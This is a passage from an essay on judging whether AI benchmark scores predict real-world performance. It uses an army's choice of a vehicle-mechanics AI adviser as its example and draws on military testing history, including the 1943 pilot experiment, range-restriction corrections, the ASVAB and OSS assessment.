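An equation scores 1 if its predictions are perfect, 0 if they are no better than guessing the average every time, and below 0 if they are worse. On a task about characters with mistaken beliefs, an equation using only the models' size and their scores on general tests scored −.28. Adding the common-sense scores raised this to .48. The gain is large but rests on only six families, and the researchers call these results descriptive.

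If the army might buy its mechanics' adviser from a supplier that wasn't in the study, it should leave out all of one supplier's advisers at a time when it tests the benchmark's predictions. A benchmark that ranks one company's advisers correctly may still fail to show whether a new supplier's adviser is better.

### What the benchmark adds to what is already known

A benchmark of vehicle faults may predict workshop results only because generally capable models do well at both. In that case, the army could instead use a general capability score, which has probably already been published. *Incremental validity* is how much a new test improves prediction when added to the information already available.

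Suppose that a general score correlates .50 with workshop results, the fault benchmark correlates .55, and the two correlate .80 with each other. The squared correlation for the best combination of the two is

*R*² = (.50² + .55² − 2 × .50 × .55 × .80) / (1 − .80²) = .31

so the combined correlation is .56. The fault benchmark has added .06 to the general score's .50. If the two tests correlated only .30 with each other, the combination would reach .65, although neither test would be any better on its own.

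A test with respectable validity can still add nothing to the tests already in use. Carretta and Ree describe an interview that the US Air Force tried on 223 trainee pilots. The interview scores had an average correlation of .21 with passing the course, but adding them to the existing written and computer tests didn't improve the prediction.

Small gains are also very hard to detect. Peterson and colleagues cite an estimate that a study needs about 500 people for a 90 percent chance of detecting a rise from .59 to .61, and should begin with 1,000 to allow for dropouts and careless answers. An army will not have workshop results for 500 unrelated AI systems, but it can look for larger gains across models, or answer a narrower question by comparing the tests across types of fault within one adviser.

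A new test can have an unfair advantage over an old one if people take it closer to the performance measure, or more often. When recruits took the ASVAB twice, the second score predicted performance better than the first, perhaps because their abilities had changed in between or because the second attempt contained less error. The new test may have had this advantage in Project A's concurrent study, where adding the temperament questionnaire to soldiers' old ASVAB scores raised the correlation with effort and leadership from .31 to .42. The longitudinal study found no such gain. The army should therefore run the general test and the fault benchmark on the same version of each adviser and the same number of times.

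### Trying the adviser on past cases, then in silence

A validation study across models shows whether benchmark scores are worth using, but the army also needs to know whether a particular adviser works before installing it. *Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI* (2026) likewise argues that hospitals should use benchmarks only to find candidates, and rely on studies of new patients to justify deployment. It notes that many medical systems that were accurate on old records have failed in practice, while some with modest benchmark scores have helped patients.

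Medicine also has reporting standards that the army could use as checklists. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers small early trials with real users, and CONSORT-AI (2020) covers randomised trials. Researchers following either standard should identify the AI system precisely, describe who used it and how it fitted into their work, and report its errors. Four stages of increasing risk would suit the mechanics' adviser, though neither standard prescribes a fixed series of trials. The sample sizes and stopping points below are invented.

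The army first removes the confirmed cause from each of 400 closed repair orders and asks the adviser to name it. This is cheap and endangers nobody, and if the adviser gets 75 percent right, the margin of error is about four points. The orders should be more recent than the adviser's training data. The result may still overstate the adviser's accuracy, because mechanics often fill in the form after the repair, so their description of the symptoms may reveal the cause, and because the files leave out faults that nobody ever solved. Mechanics without the adviser find 60 percent of faults within an hour, so the army should stop if the adviser names a smaller share of the causes. A weaker adviser might still be useful as a second opinion, but that would need its own trial.

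In the second stage, *silent running*, the adviser works on live jobs but the mechanics don't see its advice. Six workshops feed it the symptoms and readings from 600 jobs over three months, and the army later compares its diagnoses with the confirmed causes. This shows whether the adviser handles incomplete descriptions and network dropouts. This stage can't show whether mechanics would follow the advice, or what would happen if the adviser could request another measurement from them.

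The risk is small, but the adviser might detect a failing brake that the mechanic has missed. Someone outside the workshop should see any such warning at once and be able to stop the truck from leaving. The army should end the trial if the adviser's accuracy is more than ten percentage points below its accuracy on past cases, or if it gives no usable answer in more than one in 20 jobs.

Silent running is also the cheapest way to validate the benchmark. Ten advisers can diagnose the same 600 jobs at once, so none gets easier faults than the others. This gives the correlation ten data points, one per adviser, but they only show how well advisers perform when working alone.

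### Supervised use and a randomised comparison

Next, to find out how people use the adviser, 12 mechanics in two workshops try it on 150 jobs, and a senior mechanic approves every repair before it goes ahead. The mechanics may misread the screen, ignore good advice or accept bad advice too readily. To test the last of these, the army could give training trucks 20 faults that it knows the adviser gets wrong, and count how often the mechanics notice the mistake.

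The success rate at this stage proves little, since the senior mechanic will correct some of the mistakes and there is no comparison group. The 150 jobs are also too few to rule out rare dangerous errors. The army should stop at once if unsafe advice gets past the senior mechanic. If the supplier then changes the model, the new version should go back to silent running.

Only the fourth stage, a randomised comparison, can show whether the adviser makes a difference. The army claims that the adviser raises the proportion of faults found within an hour from 60 to 75 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting a gain of that size, the army needs about 200 jobs with the adviser and 200 without, if the jobs are independent.

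It could toss a coin for each job, but mechanics would learn from the adviser and use what they had learned on the jobs without it. Randomising whole workshops avoids most of this, at a cost. Jobs in one workshop share the same staff and tools, so their results tend to be alike. If two jobs in the same workshop correlate .05, and each workshop contributes 25 jobs, the army has to multiply its sample by

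1 + (25 − 1) × .05 = 2.2

It then needs 440 jobs in each group, or 18 workshops with the adviser and 18 without. A correlation that looks negligible thus raises the total from 400 jobs to 900.

The analysis should count every eligible job in the workshops that received the adviser, including those where the mechanic never opened it. Excluding those jobs would show how well the adviser works for mechanics who choose to use it, but the army has to pay for it everywhere. If mechanics with the adviser find exactly 75 percent of the faults in a trial of this size, the plausible range is about 69 to 81 percent, so the army would know that the adviser helped but not that it met the standard.

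The army will want to check the results before the study ends, in case the adviser is doing harm. Each check adds to the risk of a false positive, and five checks at the usual 5 percent significance level raise that risk to about 14 percent. The army should therefore require much stronger evidence to stop early for success than for harm, and let people with no stake in the purchase decide whether to stop.

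Few advisers will reach this stage, because the army will have rejected low scorers at the start and dropped others along the way. Its best field evidence will therefore come from a few systems with similarly high benchmark scores.

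## Allowing for a narrowed or widened range of scores

If an army fields only AI advisers that scored between 88 and 92 percent on a benchmark, the scores will probably be poor predictors of results in the workshop, even if the benchmark is a good one. Scores that close together can't account for much of the difference between advisers, and the army has no field results for the advisers that scored 60 percent. *Range restriction* is a change in a correlation, usually a fall, that arises because researchers studied only selected cases. To measure it directly, researchers have to accept everyone regardless of score, then compare the correlation in the whole group with the correlation among those who would normally have been accepted. The US Army Air Forces did this in 1943 with more than a thousand men who wanted to be pilots.

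### The 1943 pilot experiment

The Army Air Forces normally chose pilots in two steps. Applicants first took a written Qualifying Examination. Those who passed took a longer battery of written and apparatus tests, whose results psychologists combined into a *stanine*, a score from 1 to 9 with an average of 5. By early 1943 the psychologists knew that high scorers did well in training. But they had seen few low scorers attempt it, and they would see even fewer as the minimum score rose.

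*The Aviation Psychology Program in the Army Air Forces* (Flanagan, 1948) describes the resistance psychologists met when they proposed to train a group of men regardless of their test scores. Some regular officers thought it unwise to run a study that might expose serious defects in a procedure that seemed to work. Others said that such research belonged in peacetime, or that the tests had already proved their value. One officer pointed out that the psychologists wanted to admit a thousand men whatever their scores while also asking for a higher minimum score. The two requests were compatible, since only the low scorers' results could show how much raising the minimum would help. The study was approved on 21 June 1943.

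About 40 examining boards across the country recruited the men. Applicants still had to pass the physical examination, but the boards ignored their marks on the Qualifying Examination, which 42 percent of them failed. The recruits also agreed to skip the usual college course, so that the results would come sooner. They were all applicants rather than a random sample of young men, which suited the purpose because the Army Air Forces had to choose among applicants.

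The flying schools received these men mixed in with ordinary cadets, under orders that didn't identify them. Their service records left out their stanines, so instructors couldn't favour the high scorers. (The concealment may not have been perfect. Schools had instructions to wire headquarters about any man whose stanine was missing, and an alert officer might have guessed why.)

Of the 1,143 men who started, 265 graduated, or 23 percent.

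| Pilot stanine | Men | Graduated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–3 | 442 | 4% |
| 4–6 | 502 | 27% |
| 7–9 | 199 | 57% |

The scores clearly separated good prospects from bad ones, and nobody with a stanine of 1 graduated. But the minimum stanine of 7 that the Army Air Forces required from October 1944 would have excluded 152 of the 265 graduates.

Twenty of the men in the experiment had accidents in training aircraft, and four of the accidents were fatal. All four men in the fatal accidents had stanines below 7, though three were breaking flying regulations at the time.

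### How far the correlations fell

Thorndike gives correlations with success in training for 1,036 of the men, and again for the 136 of them who met the late-war standard of passing the Qualifying Examination and having a stanine of at least 7. The correlations are *biserial*, meaning that they treat passing or failing as being above or below a cutoff on a continuous, normally distributed skill.

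| Test | All 1,036 men | 136 qualified men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot stanine | .64 | .18 |
| General Information | .46 | .20 |
| Instrument Comprehension | .45 | .27 |
| Mechanical Principles | .44 | .03 |
| Complex Coordination | .40 | −.03 |
| Arithmetic Reasoning | .27 | .18 |
| Finger Dexterity | .18 | .00 |

Researchers who had seen only the qualified men would have wrongly concluded that the stanine was nearly useless and no better than a test of arithmetic. They would have discarded the coordination test, in which a man worked a set of aircraft-like controls, although it was one of the more useful tests in the battery. They might also have replaced the whole battery with only one of its parts, Instrument Comprehension.

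### Correcting for direct selection

Karl Pearson worked out how to correct for this in 1903. When people get in purely on the predictor, the estimated correlation in the whole group is

*R* = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

where *r* is the correlation among those selected and *u* is the standard deviation of scores in the whole group divided by the standard deviation among those selected. If selection hasn't narrowed the scores, *u* is 1 and the correction changes nothing. The formula depends on two assumptions. Performance has to rise in a straight line with the score, and people with the same score have to vary in performance by the same amount at every level.

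The 1943 data allow a test of the formula, because the correlation for the whole group is known. The 136 qualified men were 13 percent of the 1,036. If scores were normally distributed and these men were the top 13 percent, their standard deviation would be about .43 of the whole group's, so *u* would be about 2.3. A correlation of .64 should then have fallen to about .34, but it fell to .18. Applied in reverse, the formula corrects .18 only to about .39, which is still far below .64.

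Chance could barely explain the shortfall. A correlation of .18 from 136 men has a 95 percent range of about .01 to .34 by the usual approximation. Correcting both ends gives .03 to .64. The real range is wider, because biserial correlations vary more from sample to sample than ordinary ones.

The qualified men also had to pass two tests, but the formula accounts for only one. This probably didn't matter much, because the stanine's validity fell by less than .10 when Flanagan's colleagues removed only the men who had failed the Qualifying Examination.

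The assumptions are a more likely problem. A biserial correlation requires skill to be normally distributed, and if it was normal among all the applicants, it can't also have been normal among the best of them. Instructors may also have found it harder to tell a good student from a very good one than a bad student from a good one. Thorndike suspected that things other than flying skill increasingly decided who failed, because the schools still felt pressure to fail a fixed proportion as abler men entered training. That pressure can't fully explain the 1943 result, because the 136 men trained alongside everyone else. But a follow-up of 15 high scorers who had failed also suggests that things other than flying skill mattered. The investigator mostly blamed poor motivation, personal worries and bad relations with instructors, and the psychologists found no pattern in the men's test scores that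 would have predicted their failure.

Thorndike also reports a check of the formula on artificial data with a known correlation of .50. The formula always underestimated this correlation, by 20 percent in the most extreme case, where selection excluded 60 percent of applicants and only a tenth of the whole population would have failed. In real data from 20 classes of pilots, about 137,000 men in all, the correction raised the typical correlation from .41 to .52.

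### Indirect selection

The fall in the coordination test's correlation from .40 to −.03 needs a different explanation, because the men qualified on the stanine, which combined that test with others. A man with poor coordination could reach a stanine of 7 only by doing well on the other tests. Among the qualified men, poor coordination therefore tended to go with other strengths, which offset it.

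This is *indirect* range restriction, in which selection on one measure distorts the correlation between two others. If 1 is the test, 2 is performance and 3 is the measure used for selection, the correction is

*R*<sub>12</sub> = [*r*<sub>12</sub> + *r*<sub>13</sub>*r*<sub>23</sub>(*u*² − 1)] / √{[1 + *r*<sub>13</sub>²(*u*² − 1)] [1 + *r*<sub>23</sub>²(*u*² − 1)]}

where *u* now refers to the spread of measure 3. Assume that the coordination test correlated .70 with the stanine among all the applicants. Working backwards from the whole group's figures, the formula then predicts a correlation of about .05 among the qualified men, which is close to what happened. The same thing could happen to an army that buys advisers on a general capability index and then asks whether a benchmark of vehicle faults predicts their results. An adviser that is weak on vehicle faults will have reached the shortlist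 only by being strong at something else.

Often several measures have narrowed the group in turn. A combat pilot, for example, had passed the Qualifying Examination, reached the required stanine and completed each stage of training. Pearson also gave a general solution for this *multivariate* case. It uses the correlations among all the measures involved in selection, so researchers have to know what those measures were. They also have to assume straight-line relationships and equal scatter for all of them. *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991), which reviews such corrections for military studies, warns that selection can magnify the errors when these assumptions fail. This warning also applies to the corrected validities that the JPM Project reported.

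### The dispute over excessive correction

The formula corrected too little in the pilot experiment, but recent arguments in personnel psychology are about overcorrection, usually caused by the value of *u* that researchers put into the formula.

Most studies of hiring tests report the spread of scores among employees but not among applicants. Researchers who combine many studies in a *meta-analysis* have therefore tended to take the average ratio of the two spreads (*u*) from the few studies that report both and apply it to all of them. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argue that this practice has seriously inflated the results. The studies that report both spreads are predictive, and the employer may have used the test itself to choose whom to hire. Most of the rest are concurrent studies of existing staff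 hired in some other way, such as by interview.

A European meta-analysis of 120 studies of cognitive ability tests had values of *u* for 20 of them, averaging 1.61. Applying that average to all 120 studies, and also correcting for unreliable performance measures, raised the average validity from .29 to .62, but 78 percent of the studies were of current employees.

For those employees, Sackett and colleagues calculate that restriction is usually slight. If an employer hires the top half of applicants on a test, the standard deviation of their scores falls to .60 of its original value, and *u* is 1.67. If it hires them on an interview that correlates .50 or less with the test, the standard deviation stays at about .90 or above unless the employer takes fewer than one applicant in ten. Sackett and colleagues found no pair of common selection methods that correlate much above .50. They recommend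 leaving concurrent studies uncorrected when nobody knows the applicants' spread, because they prefer a small underestimate to a large overestimate. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report that on this basis the validity of cognitive ability tests, long quoted as .51, drops by .20.

However, validity can change a lot even when the spread of test scores changes little. Suppose a test's true validity is .40 and the employer hired the top 30 percent of applicants on an interview that correlates .50 with the test. The standard deviation of test scores falls by only a tenth. If the interview predicts performance only through what it shares with the test, the test's validity among those hired is .37, and ignoring restriction does little harm. If the interview also predicts performance independently of the test and has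 a validity of .50, the test's validity among those hired falls to .26. The recommendation is therefore safest where the old hiring method predicted performance poorly.

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, challenged the argument and described settings in which restriction among existing staff would be substantial. Sackett and colleagues replied in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023) that such settings are uncommon and that they favour correction wherever the necessary information exists. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, objected that leaving some figures uncorrected makes it impossible to compare tests fairly. One test may look better than another only because its studies had less restriction.

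New data partly support the sceptics of correction. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates and general mental ability*, found that applicants for the same occupation now have more similar scores than in the past, and attributed this to rising education. Researchers who use the spread of scores across the whole working population as their reference therefore overcorrect. With more suitable figures, the correction was minimal in about 75 percent of cases. Fine (2025) gave the same assessment to existing and applicant consumers at two large financial institutions, nearly 3,000 people in each sample, and found no significant difference in validity between the two groups. The applicant samples had no range restriction, so the comparison is fairly direct, although it isn't about hiring.

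Both sides would correct for a narrowed or widened range if they knew the spread of scores among the real applicants, but they disagree about what to assume when nobody recorded it. An army buying AI systems can avoid that assumption by running the benchmark on every candidate, including those it rejects, and calculating the standard deviation of scores for all the candidates and for those it selects.

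### When only the best systems reach the field

Suppose the mechanics' army has 30 advisers to choose from, and their benchmark scores have a standard deviation of 8 points. It installs the five with the highest scores, which have a standard deviation of 3. (These numbers are invented.) Among the five, scores correlate .20 with workshop results. The ratio *u* is 8/3, or 2.7, and the corrected correlation is .48.

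The correction should be based on the range of scores among models that the army would consider. A supplier might argue for including every model on a public leaderboard. If the standard deviation across those models is 20 points, *u* becomes 6.7 and the corrected correlation becomes .81. But the leaderboard includes small and obsolete models that the army would never consider, so the .81 doesn't apply to the army's choice. Including them is the same mistake as using the whole working population to represent the applicants for one job.

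The corrected correlation of .48 is of very little use because it comes from only five systems. The 95 percent confidence interval for the original correlation of .20 runs from −.83 to .92, and the correction widens it to −.97 to .99.

A better remedy is to repeat the 1943 experiment. The Army Air Forces had to put low scorers in aircraft, but an army can test low-scoring advisers in silent running, at little cost or risk. It should test all 30 candidates if it can, or choose some at random. Picking the five best and the five worst for a clear contrast would cause *range enhancement*, in which the correlation rises because the systems tested vary more than the full list of candidates. The formula for direct selection can correct for this too, with *u* below 1. If the chosen systems had a standard deviation of 12 points and a correlation of .60, the estimate for all the candidates would be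 .45.

For results that depend on mechanics using the adviser, though, the army may still have data only on systems good enough to install.

### Scores at the ceiling

Scores can also bunch together because the test is too easy. A benchmark is *saturated* when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it hardly distinguishes them. *One Capability or Many?* cites a 2026 study by Akhtar and colleagues, who found that nearly half of 60 benchmarks were saturated and that older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated.

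As scores approach the maximum, real differences between systems shrink until they are no larger than the sampling error from the choice of questions. For example, advisers might average 70 percent on a benchmark of 500 questions, with true differences that have a standard deviation of 8 points. Sampling error is about 2 points, so the reliability of the scores is about .94. Two years later, the advisers average 98 percent and the true differences have a standard deviation of .6 points. Sampling error is also about .6 points, so reliability has dropped to about .48. If the ability behind the scores correlates .60 with workshop results at both times, the observed correlation falls from .58 to .42.

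Correcting for range restriction doesn't solve this problem. The correction works when people left out of the study by selection still have scores, because a formula can use the spread of those scores. But if two advisers both get every question right, no calculation can show which is better, because the test didn't measure the difference. The army needs harder questions. It should also check whether the highest achievable score is really 100 percent, since faulty marking can lower it, as it did in SWE-bench Verified.

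The Army Air Forces' test scores and training outcomes both had ceilings. About a tenth of the men tested for pilot training received extra credit for flying experience, but nobody could have a stanine above 9, so scores piled up there. Thorndike thinks this may have distorted the corrections for pilots. In some bombardier classes, every student with certain stanines graduated, so there was no difference in outcome among them for a test to predict. A field trial of AI advisers would have the same problem if most of its cases were as easy as a flat battery, because nearly every adviser would get them right.

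### When generations of models are pooled

Researchers who have too few models will be tempted to add older ones. This is likely to raise the correlation greatly, because newer models usually do better than older ones at almost everything.

Take four generations of advisers, equally numerous, whose average scores are −3, −1, 1 and 3 on both the benchmark and the workshop measure. Within each generation, both measures have a variance of 1 and correlate only .2. The generation averages have a variance of (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5, so each measure has a total variance of 5 + 1 = 6. The covariance is 5 + .2 = 5.2. The correlation across all the advisers is therefore

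*r* = 5.2 / 6 = .87

Almost all of the pooled correlation comes from progress between generations. If the benchmark had no relationship with workshop results within a generation, the pooled correlation would still be .83. If the correlation within a generation were −.2, so that higher scorers tended to do worse, the pooled figure would be .80. In that case, an army choosing among this year's advisers could be better off buying the lowest scorer, despite the validity coefficient of .80.

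In this example, an adviser's generation predicts workshop results better than the benchmark does. Generation alone correlates .91 with workshop results, and adding the benchmark raises that only to about .92. The formula for range restriction doesn't expose the problem either. When the benchmark's correlation of .87 is adjusted to the spread of scores within one generation, the formula gives .58. This is too high, because the formula assumes that a one-point difference on the benchmark goes with the same difference in the workshop within a generation as between generations. Here a one-point lead over an adviser of the same generation goes with only .2 points more in the workshop, compared with a whole point for a one-point gain from one generation to the next.

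*One Capability or Many?* indicates how strongly real benchmark scores correlate with models' release dates. It analyses a public leaderboard as of 6 July 2026, mainly using 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks. (A configuration is one model at one setting, such as a level of reasoning effort.) Scores on the different benchmarks were closely correlated, at .79 on average. *Factor analysis*, a method that summarises what a set of scores have in common, produced one dominant general factor. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in that factor (*R*² = .505), which corresponds to a correlation of about .71.

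The paper then removed the trend over time from each benchmark and repeated the analysis. The general factor's share of the variation the benchmarks shared fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. This 14.9-point drop was just short of the analysis plan's 15-point threshold, and its 95 percent interval ran from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. With only one configuration per model, the drop was 24.1 points. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, although the factor is strongly linked to release date.

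Some of the shared trend with release date is real improvement, because newer models have better data and training methods. The leaderboard contains no field results, so it can't show how much pooling inflates a benchmark's correlation with actual work. It does show that models released at different times differ in a way that affects nearly every benchmark at once, the same condition that produced .87 in the invented example. The paper advises buyers to compare models released at about the same time.

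### Which systems to include and which figures to report

The mechanics' army should study the systems it will have to choose from. Before the trial, it should list every adviser that is on sale, can run in its workshops and came out within a fixed period, such as the past six months. It should put all of them, or a random sample if there are too many, into silent running, without excluding any for a low benchmark score. If the decision is whether to replace a three-year-old adviser with a new one, the army should compare those two directly, because a correlation across many models answers that question only indirectly.

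The army should report the uncorrected correlation among these candidates as the main figure, with its range of uncertainty and the number of systems and model families. If some candidates have no field results, it should put the corrected correlation beside the uncorrected one and give both standard deviations, so readers can see how much the correction depends on them. A correction with *u* above about 2 deserves little trust. The pilot experiment had a ratio of that size, 136 men and an unusually clear record of how selection worked, but its corrected correlation was still only .39, when the true correlation was .64.

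If one six-month period contains too few advisers, the army can combine several periods by subtracting each period's average from both the benchmark scores and the workshop results, then correlating what remains. In the example of the four generations, this would recover the correlation of .2, with a 95 percent range of about −.25 to .58 if each generation had six unrelated advisers. That range is disappointingly wide for 24 systems, but the pooled correlation of .87 would only have hidden the uncertainty. If the army reports the pooled correlation, it should state that it covers several generations and show next to it how well release date alone correlates with the workshop results.

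It should also report the slope, which is how many more faults per hundred an adviser finds for each extra benchmark point. If the relationship is a straight line, selecting systems by their benchmark scores makes the slope less certain but doesn't systematically change it. The slope is also easier to use than a correlation. If each point is worth half a fault per hundred, an adviser that scores four points higher should find two more faults per hundred, and the army can decide whether that is worth the price.

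## How well military tests predicted job performance

The JPM Project gives the best indication of how large a validity coefficient to expect. Across 23 military jobs, AFQT scores correlated with hands-on performance at a median of .26, or .38 after correction for range restriction. The National Research Council considers a correlation of that size to have considerable practical use. The correlation was positive in every job but varied a good deal.

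| Job | Uncorrected | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marine machine-gunner | .49 | .66 |
| Marine rifleman | .40 | .55 |
| Army administrative specialist | .35 | .49 |
| Air Force precision measuring equipment specialist | .28 | .66 |
| *Median of 23 jobs* | *.26* | *.38* |
| Navy radioman | .22 | .15 |
| Army vehicle mechanic | .13 | .13 |
| Air Force jet engine mechanic | .10 | .29 |
| Air Force air traffic controller | .10 | .16 |

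Sampling error would account for only about a quarter of the variance in the uncorrected coefficients if the roughly 7,000 people in the study had been divided evenly among the jobs. The rest presumably reflects differences in the jobs, their performance tests, and how narrowly each service had selected its people.

Some of the corrections are very large. One raises a correlation from .28 to .66, which under the formula for direct selection requires applicants' scores to vary three times as much as those of the people studied. The 1943 pilot experiment gives little reason to trust a correction of that size. The corrected median of .38 is therefore less certain than the uncorrected .26, although .26 is probably too low for applicants in general.

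### The right test for the job

The AFQT, which covers only verbal and mathematical ability, barely predicted the performance of vehicle mechanics, with a correlation of .13 both before and after correction. The ASVAB's subtest on cars and workshop practice had an uncorrected correlation of .26, twice as high, followed by mechanical comprehension at .20 and electronics at .19. For administrative specialists, those three subtests were the worst predictors and the two mathematics subtests were the best, at about .30.

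Choosing subtests to suit the job usually made less difference than this. In the 13 Army and Marine Corps jobs with both figures, the services' own combinations of subtests had a median corrected correlation of .50, compared with .46 for the AFQT. But for vehicle mechanics, the combination raised the corrected correlation from .13 to .28. An army choosing an AI adviser for its mechanics therefore has some reason to try a benchmark of vehicle faults as well as a general capability index, but it would still have to check which one better predicts the performance of AI systems.

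A test can also predict better for some groups than for others. On average, the services' combinations correlated .22 with hands-on performance among Black recruits and .29 among nonminority recruits. The gap was much wider for written tests of job knowledge, at .26 and .43. Relying on the written tests alone would have greatly overestimated the difference in how well the combinations predicted hands-on performance. Many of the samples were small, and seven of the 21 jobs had hands-on results for fewer than 25 minority recruits.

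### Aptitude against experience

The Council also reports hands-on scores for 7,093 people by AFQT category and length of service. Average scores rose with experience in every AFQT category, and with AFQT category at every level of experience. People in the lowest category who had served more than three years scored slightly below people in the highest categories who were still in their first year.

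This is probably the project's most striking result, but it is easy to overinterpret. It compares different people at each stage instead of following the same people over time, so it partly depends on who stayed in the service. It also compares averages, which were nearly equal, so almost half of the experienced low scorers probably did better than the average first-year high scorer.

Experience mattered about as much as aptitude in a reanalysis of JPM data on 10,088 people, reported in *Attention Control Measures Improve the Prediction of Performance in Navy Trainees* by Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues. Hands-on performance had an average correlation of .24 with AFQT scores and .25 with time in service. Correcting for range restriction and unreliable performance measures raised the AFQT correlation to .39. Together, aptitude and experience explained less than a fifth of the variation in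 performance. As people gained experience, the advantage of high scorers stayed about the same, so the test was not just identifying those who learned the job quickly at the start.

### Technical skill, effort and discipline

Hands-on tests measure what soldiers can do, but it also matters what they will do when nobody is testing them. Campbell and Zook call these "can do" and "will do" performance. Project A's researchers collected about 270 measurements on each soldier and grouped them into five kinds of performance: core technical proficiency, general soldiering proficiency, effort and leadership, personal discipline, and physical fitness and military bearing.

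Ability tests were the best predictors of the two kinds of proficiency, core technical and general soldiering. Adding new tests of spatial ability to the ASVAB raised the average correlation by only .02 for core technical proficiency and .03 for general soldiering, so the ASVAB already covered most of what such tests could contribute. Questionnaires about temperament and interests added little to the prediction of either kind of proficiency, but they improved the prediction of effort, discipline and fitness, and predicted some of these better than any ability test did.

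In the concurrent study, the temperament questionnaire predicted effort and leadership only slightly better than the ASVAB did, and its correlation with them was even lower when new recruits answered it.

The Official ASVAB site gives a much higher correlation, .69, between combinations of ASVAB subtests and core technical proficiency among soldiers in their second tour of duty. The .69 isn't comparable with the AFQT's .38, because core technical proficiency included written tests of job knowledge, which share a format with the ASVAB, and because the .69 may include statistical corrections that the site doesn't mention.

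### Watching candidates under pressure

Another approach is to make the test more like the job. The Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the US wartime agency for espionage and sabotage, began doing this after some people it had sent overseas couldn't cope with the danger. Psychologists and psychiatrists observed candidates for three days at a country estate called Station S, or for one day at Station W in Washington. *The Office of Strategic Services Psychological Selection Program* (Banks, 1995) describes an exercise in which a candidate had ten minutes to build a large wooden frame with two helpers. The helpers were stooges, one apparently incompetent and the other aggressive. Nobody finished in time, and several candidates attacked the helpers.

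The OSS Assessment Staff's *Assessment of Men* (1948) gives correlations between assessors' ratings of candidates' fitness for the job and four later appraisals of their work. The number of people is in brackets, and some correlations include a correction for range restriction.

| Source of the appraisal | Station S | Station W |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OSS psychologists' inquiries overseas | .37 (88) | .53 (83) |
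| Interviews with returning colleagues | .19 (93) | .21 (173) |
| Commanders' comments | .23 (64) | .15 (158) |
| Interviews before reassignment | .08 (53) | .30 (178) |

The staff admitted that none of their calculations showed the assessment to be "of great value". They had expected the overseas inquiries to be the best measure of performance, and said the high correlations made them more inclined to think so. The high correlations are a poor reason to prefer the top row, but a better one is that the investigators seldom knew how a candidate had been rated, since the ratings stayed in Washington and candidates had used false names during the assessment.

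The appraisals themselves were unreliable. Colleagues' ratings of the same person correlated only .30 to .41, and the four kinds of appraisal correlated .46 to .59 with one another. Many people also ended up in a different job from the one the OSS had assessed them for. Among the 31 people from Station S who did get the intended job, the correlation with returning colleagues' appraisals was .39 instead of .19, but the sample is too small to prove much.

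Three days of observation produced no better predictions than one. Station W, which observed candidates for one day, did slightly better than Station S, which took three, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and Station S's candidates were bound for more dangerous work. The staff thought the extra information was wasted because they had only a vague idea of what the candidates would be doing. The extra information from a long, elaborate evaluation of an AI system could easily be wasted in the same way if nobody has analysed the job first.

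Banks is more favourable to the programme, and cites an estimate by the psychologist Jerry Wiggins that Station S made the right decision in 77 percent of cases, compared with 63 percent for random selection. Banks also notes that only two of the 2,372 people assessed at Station S later had severe breakdowns, against 52 in the whole OSS, which had perhaps 20,000 members. At the overall rate, about six of those assessed would have had breakdowns. Chance alone would produce two or fewer about one time in 18. The assessed recruits had also joined later in the war, so they had less time to break down.

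In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a similar experience in the Israeli army of the 1950s. He and a colleague watched groups of officer candidates try to get themselves and a log over a wall without the log touching the wall or the ground. They used what they saw to forecast how well each candidate would do in officer training. When the training school reported its results, the forecasts were little better than guesses. Kahneman was struck that this did not reduce their confidence in the next forecast, and he called this the "illusion of validity".

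Kahneman had more success with the interviews that the army used to assign recruits to combat units. Interviewers had relied on a general impression, which was almost worthless as a predictor. Kahneman had them ask factual questions about six traits and score each trait separately. He then compared the scores with commanders' later ratings of several hundred soldiers. The total of the six scores predicted the ratings much better than the old impressions had, and so did a general impression formed after scoring the traits. Kahneman gives no coefficient, but judges that the interview went from useless to moderately useful.

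The OSS exercises and the Israeli log exercise resembled the job much more than a multiple-choice test does, but neither predicted performance reliably. A benchmark of simulated repairs would therefore need validating as much as a written benchmark would.

### The ASVAB evidence since 1990

The services have published little new evidence on how well the ASVAB predicts performance on the job. The latest official review, the Office of People Analytics' *Validity Evidence Supporting the Uses of ASVAB Scores* (2024), contains no new validity coefficients. Its evidence that the ASVAB predicts success in each service comes from four publications from 1981 to 1991 and concerns results in training.

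*Armed Services Vocational Battery (ASVAB)* (Welsh, Kucinkas and Curran, 1990) reviewed 172 studies. The AFQT and four other combinations of subtests all correlated about .55 to .60 with final grades in technical training, after correction for range restriction. Correlations with other criteria, including job performance, were lower. The AFQT's median correlation of .38 with hands-on tests fits that pattern. An army that had only training grades would considerably overestimate how well the test predicts job performance.

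Some critics want the services to allow calculators in the ASVAB, since people use them everywhere else. In the 2024 review, the Office of People Analytics replies that the services would then have to validate the mathematics scores again, because all the existing evidence comes from people who took the test without calculators. By the same reasoning, an army that validated a benchmark on AI systems without tools would have to repeat the study if it later gave them a search engine or a fault-code database.

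Recent research has mostly tried to supplement the ASVAB. Burgoyne and colleagues gave Navy and Marine trainees tests of *attention control*, the ability to concentrate on a task and ignore distractions. One test flashes an asterisk on one side of the screen, and the trainee has to look at the other side to spot a letter. The Navy needs better predictors of success in air traffic control training, because only 41 percent of 3,447 students between 2014 and 2022 passed the course without an academic setback.

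Among 119 student controllers, attention control accounted for 9.1 percent of the variation in academic performance that no other test explained, and the AFQT accounted for 5.2 percent. Among 78 student flight officers, attention control accounted for 11.8 percent of the variation in classroom results but only 4.3 percent in flying results. Among 293 student pilots, the largest group, it added little, and the gain wasn't statistically significant. The outcomes measured were again training results, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

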